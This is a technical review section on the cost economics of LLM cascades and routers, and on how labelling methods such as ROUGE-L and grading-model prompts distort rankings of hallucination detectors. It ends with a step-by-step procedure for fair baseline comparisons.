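Detectors are commonly used to send flagged questions to a stronger model. A *router* selects a model before any model answers, while a *cascade* runs a cheap model first and continues only if its answer is not accepted. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that the cost of a cascade includes every model it calls. A flagged question in a cascade therefore costs more than asking the strong model directly.

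Let $c_S$ be the cost of the small model's answer, $d$ the cost of the detector, $c_L$ the cost of the large model's answer, and $r$ the share of questions flagged. Let $v$ be the cost of giving the user a wrong answer. Finally, let $m$ be the share of all questions on which the small model is wrong and the detector misses it, and $u$ the share that the detector leaves unflagged but the large model would get wrong. The cascade is cheaper than always using the large model if

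$$c_S + d + v\,m < (1-r)\,c_L + v\,u$$

Errors on flagged questions don't affect the comparison because the large model answers those questions with or without the cascade. Suppose the large model costs 2 cents per question, the small model and detector together cost 0.4 cents, and the detector flags 30% of questions. The cascade then saves 0.7 × 2 − 0.4 = 1 cent per question. If $m$ is 6% and $u$ is 1%, it also makes five more errors per 100 questions than the large model alone, so it saves money overall only if an error costs less than 20 cents. An error may cost less than that in film recommendations, but hardly in medical advice.

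The cascade must also beat always keeping the small model's answer. It does so if $d + r\,c_L$ is less than $v$ times the net share of errors it corrects, which subtracts the cases where the large model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also puts a dollar price on delay and on declining to answer.

Calibrated confidence gives the probability $p$ that the small model's answer is wrong. If the large model would be wrong with probability $q$, it is worth paying for when $v(p-q) > c_L$, where $v$ is the cost of an error and $c_L$ is the large model's price per question. With $v$ at \$1, $c_L$ at 2 cents and $q$ at 5%, the system should use the large model whenever $p$ is above 7%. UCCI, a 2026 method described in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control*, follows this approach by converting uncertainty into error probabilities and choosing the threshold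 by cost.

### Routing with Meta Ranking

Liu and colleagues tested a cascade on their English and Chinese exam questions and on translation between the two languages. LLaMA-2 handled English and ChatGLM-2 handled Chinese, and flagged questions went to GPT-3.5-turbo. Phi-2 compared the exam answers, and a separate quality-scoring model compared the translations. The overall score averages accuracy on the exams and three measures of translation quality.

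The last column is not theirs. It gives the score one would expect from sending that share of questions to GPT-3.5-turbo at random, assuming that the share of tokens equals the share of questions:

| Strategy | Overall score | Share of API tokens | Expected from random routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models only (calculated) | 51.5 | 0 | 51.5 |
| Entropy | 52.39 | 0.38 | 54.7 |
| Random | 53.50 | 0.45 | 55.3 |
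| Meta Ranking | 57.46 | 0.42 | 55.0 |
| Meta Ranking, references scored by the gap between models | 54.66 | 0.24 | 53.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo only | 59.95 | 1.00 | 59.95 |

Meta Ranking achieved about 70% of the improvement that GPT-3.5-turbo would have added, using 42% of the tokens. Its lead over random routing is probably closer to 2.4 points than the published 4.0, because the published random score is too low. The entropy router did worse than chance, which would be expected if its rule was reversed.

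The discrepancy is much larger in a second test, where OpenChat-3.5 and Yi passed questions to GPT-4-turbo. On the English exams, OpenChat-3.5 scored 45.4 and GPT-4-turbo 72.9, so routing 44% of the questions at random should give about 57.5, but the published random score is 46.6. Meta Ranking scored 64.7, clearly above both figures. Across all tasks, it scored 64.33 with 43% of the API tokens, compared with 67.59 for GPT-4-turbo alone.

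API tokens are also only part of the cost. In the translation test with GPT-3.5-turbo, the cascade used about 40,100 API tokens instead of 87,200, but its small local models processed another 82,800. It processed more tokens in total and was cheaper only because the local tokens cost less. The API figures also exclude the comparisons.

### Later routing results

Pishehvar and colleagues show how easily the detector can cost more than it saves. If it needs $k$ answers from the small model, and one answer from the large model costs $\gamma$ times as much as one from the small model, the cascade saves computation only if

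$$\gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

They tested this on 250 GSM8K problems, using the 1- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and a form of semantic entropy computed on the final answers. With ten samples and 56% of the problems passed to the large model, the cascade answered 52.8% correctly, compared with 48.4% for the large model alone and 43.5% for random routing at the same rate. The cascade beat the large model because the small one sometimes solved problems that the large one got wrong. But by the formula, the cascade saves compute only if a call to the large model takes more than about 23 times as much compute as a call to the small one, and the large model has only about 12 times as many parameters. By that measure, the cascade used 39% more compute than always calling the large model.

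Five samples detected errors about as well as ten, and using five changed the conclusion. Combining their entropy with token probabilities and passing 40% of the problems to the large model gave 50.8% accuracy at 18% lower cost than the large model alone. These figures are best cases because the researchers compared thresholds on the same problems they scored. The large model's accuracy is also surprisingly low, given that Qwen2.5-7B solved 90% of GSM8K problems in Gorbett and Jana's tests, possibly because answers were limited to 256 tokens. The cascade would have less room to improve on a more accurate large model.

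A probe can avoid sampling altogether. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses a probe to estimate how likely Qwen2.5-Math-7B is to solve a problem before it writes anything. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system sends the problem to GPT-OSS-20B. With a threshold of 0.6, the system matched the stronger model's accuracy of 91.2% at 17% lower cost. It never generates a small-model answer and then discards it, but it requires training the probe and having access to the small model's internal states.

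Another option is to check whether several small models agree. Pishehvar and colleagues cite a cascade by Soiffer and colleagues that matched the quality of a 70-billion-parameter model using 40% of its computation.

Sending a question to a stronger model doesn't help if that model can't answer it correctly either. On a small sample of PopQA's questions about obscure facts, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 answered only 28% correctly, and the 1-billion-parameter version answered 12%. Pishehvar and colleagues conclude that such questions require searching for information rather than using a larger model.

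*Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) studies cascades in which the small model can decline a question instead of passing it to the large model. This saves the cost of running the large model on questions where it would probably fail or decline too. On average over six benchmarks, early abstention lowered cost by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%, while abstentions rose by 4.1%.

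## How can the evaluation itself mislead?

Almost every comparison of detectors depends on labels that mark each answer as correct or wrong. Biased labels can make a weak detector look strong, and testing on more questions doesn't remove the bias.

### How a test labels an answer

Researchers label answers in four main ways. *Exact match* counts an answer as correct if it is the same string as a reference answer, usually after removing capitals and punctuation. *Word overlap* counts it as correct if it shares enough words with the reference to pass a threshold. A *grading model* classifies the answer as correct or incorrect using the question and the reference, which a detector doesn't have. *Human grading* is slow and expensive, so most studies use it only to check an automatic grader on a sample.

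The most common overlap measure is *ROUGE-L*, which was originally used for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, though not necessarily side by side. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference, and the score is usually their F1. Studies often count answers that score above 0.3 or 0.5 as correct.

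*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference answer is "1813", and the model gave that year in a twelve-word sentence that also named Jane Austen. One word matches, so recall is 1, precision is 1/12 and F1 is 2/13, or about 0.15. At a threshold of 0.3, this correct answer counts as wrong, but the wrong answer "23 episodes" counts as correct because it scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes". With a one-word reference, a correct answer of $n$ words scores $2/(n+1)$, so it counts as wrong at this threshold if it has six or more words.

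A detector that simply prefers short answers can then look good. Suppose a model answers six questions that have one-word references:

| Words in the answer | Truth | ROUGE-L | Label at a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 1.00 | correct |
| 2 | wrong | 0 | wrong |
| 3 | correct | 0.50 | correct |
| 10 | correct | 0.18 | wrong |
| 11 | wrong | 0 | wrong |
| 12 | correct | 0.15 | wrong |

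The correct answer is the shorter one in four of the eight pairs, so brevity is useless for predicting correctness, with an AUROC of 0.50. Under the ROUGE labels, the answer marked correct is the shorter one in seven pairs, which raises the AUROC to 0.88. The probability of a whole answer also falls with length, so the same labeling errors inflate its AUROC.

### How much better labels changed the results

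Janiak and colleagues measured this effect on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They labelled the same answers once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a grading model. Mistral's accuracy on the search questions of NQ-Open was 7.8% according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the grading model. These are the AUROCs on NQ-Open:

| Detector | Mistral: ROUGE labels | Grading model | Llama: ROUGE labels | Grading model |
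|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |
| EigenScore (spread of internal states) | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |

Counting words beat every published method for both models with ROUGE labels, but semantic entropy came first for both with the grading model's labels. The paper reports that perplexity fell by 45.9% on Mistral, but that figure divides the difference by the lower value. The drop is 31% when measured from the starting value.

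The effect of the labeling method varies a lot. For Llama on TriviaQA, perplexity scored 0.789 with the grading model's labels and 0.733 with ROUGE. Adding five example questions with short answers to the prompt narrowed the gap between the two labeling methods for most uncertainty methods, because the models then gave answers more like the reference answers.

In another experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. Four repetitions raised the AUROC measured with ROUGE on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

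Three people also graded 200 of Mistral's answers. Both automatic graders found 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, but people agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's "wrong" labels, compared with 74% of the grading model's. The researchers chose the sample to include answers on which the two graders disagreed, so ROUGE looks worse here than it would on ordinary answers. The paper's appendix describes the sample as containing only such disagreements. That can't be right, because two graders that always disagree can't both find 96% of the same errors.

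### Random mistakes and shared biases

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that the effect of grading mistakes on the ranking of detectors depends on whether those mistakes are related to the detectors' scores. If they are unrelated, the measured AUROCs move towards 0.5 but no method gains an advantage. If the grader and the detector are both influenced by something else, such as length, the ranking is biased.

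For unrelated mistakes, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula. If the grader mislabels a random share $p$ of the answers, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}\,(1-2p) + p$$

With a labelling error rate of $p = 0.1$, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74 if half of the answers are correct. If only 5% of the answers are wrong, the same error rate lowers the score to about 0.59, because most of the answers labelled wrong are actually correct. Label noise is therefore a much bigger problem in tests of accurate models, even when it affects every detector alike.

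Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors with seven graders, four models and four datasets. Changing only the grader changed how the detectors ranked. Answer length alone was a competitive detector when the grader measured word overlap or compared embeddings, but it came last when the grader was a language model. Four people each labelled 450 answers, and the language-model graders matched their labels most closely.

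The next best grader was ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which accepts any answer that contains every word of the reference answer in order. Extra words don't affect it, but a model could pass by listing several answers, one of them correct.

Detectors and graders may share other biases that are harder to find than length. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same language model in the detector and as the grader could correlate their mistakes and make the detector look better than it is. A model's writing style might also affect both its stated confidence and the grader's judgment.

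### A grading model needs the right instructions

Replacing ROUGE with a language model doesn't guarantee good labels. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected human labels for 900 answers by three small models, and compared them with the labels from seven grading models. One prompt told the grader to count any claim that the reference doesn't support as an error. Another told it to count only claims that contradict the reference or are factually false. The table gives the agreement with the human labels on Mistral's 300 answers, measured by Cohen's kappa:

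| Grader | Unsupported claims count as errors | Only false claims count as errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 | 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.194 | 0.626 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.278 | 0.218 |

For comparison, two people who labelled 300 of the 900 answers agreed with a kappa of 0.808. With the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 marked 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers as wrong. These labels followed the prompt's instructions, since a reference such as "1813" doesn't support the claim that Jane Austen wrote the book. The strict prompt therefore brings back the bias against wordy answers. Removing the extra details from the answers reduced the share of correct answers labelled wrong from 53% to 23%.

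The study measured labels and did not rerun any detectors, so it doesn't show how much the rankings would change. Its results still show that "graded by a language model" is too vague a description of a test. The strict prompt would be right for summaries, where the user wants only what the source supports.

### Choosing a grader after seeing the results

If rankings depend on the grader, a researcher can choose the grader that suits a new method. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this could help. Their reference was an average over several grading models, and they counted how often each method ranked among the top three on question-answering tests. They then picked the most favourable grader and settings for each method:

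| Method | In the top three, average of graders | In the top three, best grader for the method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |

Researchers are similarly free to choose the threshold for counting an answer as correct, and *Position* (2026) also found that the ranking of methods became unstable as this threshold varied.

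Ielanskyi and colleagues propose computing a detector's AUROC separately with each of several grading models and prompts, then taking the mean. With one grader, the standard deviation of the result could reach 0.04, which is as large as many of the differences between published methods. Using four graders roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the graders share, and the prompted judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested often made the same mistakes.

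Another remedy is to use tasks that a program can check. The researchers used programming problems with automatic tests and writing tasks with exact constraints. These need no grading model, but a detector that works on code may not work on questions of fact. The researchers also tested whether uncertainty rises when questions are unanswerable or when the words of a passage are shuffled. This avoids grading, but it doesn't measure whether a detector finds wrong answers.

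The results are summarized with Elo ratings, which Shrivastava and colleagues used to rank answers. Here the players are detectors, and each combination of model and dataset is a match that the detector with the higher AUROC wins. A detector with a 400-point lead has odds of about ten to one of winning a match. Elo can combine studies that tested different sets of methods, but it ignores the size of each win, so a method that is always ahead by 0.001 gets a very high rating. Elo ratings should therefore be reported alongside the AUROCs.

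No method was best on every kind of task. Simple methods were often competitive, especially outside question answering, and dividing by answer length hurt performance in almost every setting.

### Is length a flaw or a real signal?

Answer length can also predict errors when the labels are good. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, for one model, the share of answers with errors rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. In Janiak and colleagues' test with example questions and a grading model, the average length of Mistral's ten samples had a mean AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.635 for perplexity and 0.732 for semantic entropy. A long answer contains more claims that can be wrong, and a model that struggles with a problem may write more.

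Length is a useful signal, but a complicated detector should add to it. On written reasoning, *U-Space* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.686 for length alone and 0.688 for a detector trained on labels. P(True) and two methods that use extra generations mostly fell below a simple entropy score when length was controlled for, though the paper's own method lost only 1.8 points.

Some detectors measure length without appearing to. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counts hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the reasoning of Qwen3-8B. On competition mathematics, this count had an AUROC of 0.807, but that fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, once the effect of length was removed. Length also transferred to new kinds of questions less well than any other signal the paper measured, so a detector that relies on it may fail on a new subject.

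Not every method has this problem. The correlation between Gabriel and Wang's first-token score and length nearly disappeared on PopQA after controlling for correctness (−0.02 to −0.04), but it remained as strong as −0.18 for one model on TriviaQA.

### Test sets that contain the answer

The questions can mislead as well as the labels. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six datasets and found that four put both a correct and a wrong answer in the model's prompt. A control that compares only the wording of the answers, without using the model, had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the four, and 0.69 to 0.89 on the other three. A detector that reads the model's internal states could get a high score on such datasets by picking up the same differences in wording.

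On HaluBench and RAGTruth, the two datasets where models wrote their answers freely, the control was no better than chance. On HaluBench, two detectors trained on internal states reached about 0.91, while every method that needs no labels was close to chance. On RAGTruth, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The held-out part of each dataset has only 100 answers, so the test could easily have missed a modest signal.

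### Do rankings hold for small, compressed models?

Programs that run on a phone or laptop often use small models stored at reduced numerical precision. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested four detectors on two such models with 3 billion parameters, each compressed to 4 bits per weight. The models answered 200 TriviaQA questions, with five extra samples per question. The table gives AUROCs with 95% confidence intervals:

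| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the samples | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |
| Token probabilities | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |

Semantic entropy ranked last on Llama and first on Qwen, while word overlap fell from first to third. The rank correlation between the two orders was −0.80, and Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking inverts between model families. The evidence for this is very weak, because with only four detectors, two random orders would have a correlation this low or lower one time in six. The four scores on Qwen also lie within 0.04 of one another, far less than the width of their intervals. It is safer to conclude that the test couldn't establish a ranking on either model.

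The intervals are wide because only 12 of Llama's answers and 5 of Qwen's are labeled correct. Llama's 6% accuracy is suspiciously low, since Hobelsberger and colleagues measured 50.1% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on TriviaQA. Compression seems unlikely to explain such a gap. The labels came from exact match with word overlap as a fallback, and this method may have marked many correct answers wrong because they were wordy.

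The word-overlap result is still useful. The detector compares an answer with the model's other samples by their words alone, and its scores were statistically tied with those of semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT. This fits Gabriel and Wang's finding that matching short answers by string works about as well as matching them by meaning. The paper describes the word-overlap detector as needing no sampling, but it uses the same five samples as the other two and only avoids using the entailment model.

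On TruthfulQA, the same four detectors had AUROCs of only 0.46 to 0.59. Mittal and Mittal blame the labels, which gave the models an implausibly high accuracy of about 60%, when comparable models usually score below 30%. Bad labels are probably part of the reason, but models may also repeat the misconceptions that TruthfulQA targets, so the detectors could have failed even with perfect labels. Only human labels could separate the two explanations.

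### Do consistency scores match human judgement?

*Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) checked automatic measures of how similar two answers are against ratings from 2,976 people. Three open models wrote ten answers to each of 100 prompts, half from CoQA and half from real conversations with chatbots. Each participant rated the similarity of five pairs of answers on a six-point scale.

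An answer's consistency is its average similarity to the other nine answers. The best existing measure, which compares embeddings, had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the human ratings. A combination of 16 statistics from the model's token outputs did about as well without comparing any answers, though the researchers first had to fit it to human ratings. For single pairs of answers, word overlap matched human judgement nearly as well as embeddings did (0.73 for ROUGE, 0.75 for the best embedding measure).

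Agreement was lower on the real conversations. The embedding measure's correlation fell from 0.91 on CoQA to 0.70 on chatbot prompts for pairs of Llama's answers, and from 0.82 to 0.68 for Gemma's. Tests on short factual questions therefore probably overstate how well these measures work in ordinary chats.

The paper gives two totals for the number of pairs, 2,938 and 756. The larger is more plausible, because participants made 14,880 ratings, at five ratings per pair. The study also measures only whether people consider answers alike, not whether the answers are true.

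### A procedure for a fair baseline test

Suppose a team has 1,200 questions with reference answers and wants to know whether a new detector improves on perplexity, semantic entropy and the model's stated confidence. The steps below would avoid most of these problems.

1. Generate one answer to each question and store it, so that all the detectors score the same answers. Make sure that no prompt contains the reference. Set 200 questions aside for tuning and keep 1,000 for the test.
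2. Write grading instructions that say whether true additions count as errors, and average the results over several graders. Have people label a random sample of answers and report how well the graders agree with them. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) also uses different grading models for the training and test answers, so that a trained detector can't gain by learning one grader's habits. None of the graders should be part of a detector.
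3. Give every method the same 200 labelled answers. A method can use them as training data, solved examples or reference pairs, or to set a threshold. If one method needs 10,000 labels, the others should get 10,000 as well.
4. Set each threshold on the tuning questions and leave it unchanged for the test. Report the precision and recall that it actually achieves there.
5. Give every method the same computing budget, counting tokens read as well as written. If the new detector makes ten extra calls per question, a baseline that compares samples should get a budget of the same size.
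6. Report the base rate and the AUROC, together with precision at a fixed recall. If 200 of the 1,000 answers are wrong and a detector has to flag 400 answers to find 160 of them, its precision at 80% recall is 0.40, twice the base rate.
7. Compute confidence intervals by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing 1,000 questions at random with replacement, recalculating the results, and repeating this many times. Do this for the difference between two detectors on the same questions, not only for each score. At an AUROC of 0.80, the interval for one detector is roughly ±0.03 if half of the answers are wrong and ±0.06 if only 5% are.
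8. Include a detector that only counts words. Then repeat the comparison on correct and wrong answers of matching length. In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026), this matching reduced the AUROC of length to between 0.50 and 0.53. Report the results before and after matching, since length may be a real signal. Checking errors separately for short and long answers also helps. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) does this at 80% recall and finds that its detector raises more false alarms on the longest answers.
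9. Repeat the test on a model from another family and on another subject. Use the old thresholds first, then set new ones on labelled answers from the new setting, to see whether only the thresholds fail to transfer or the detector's ranking does too.
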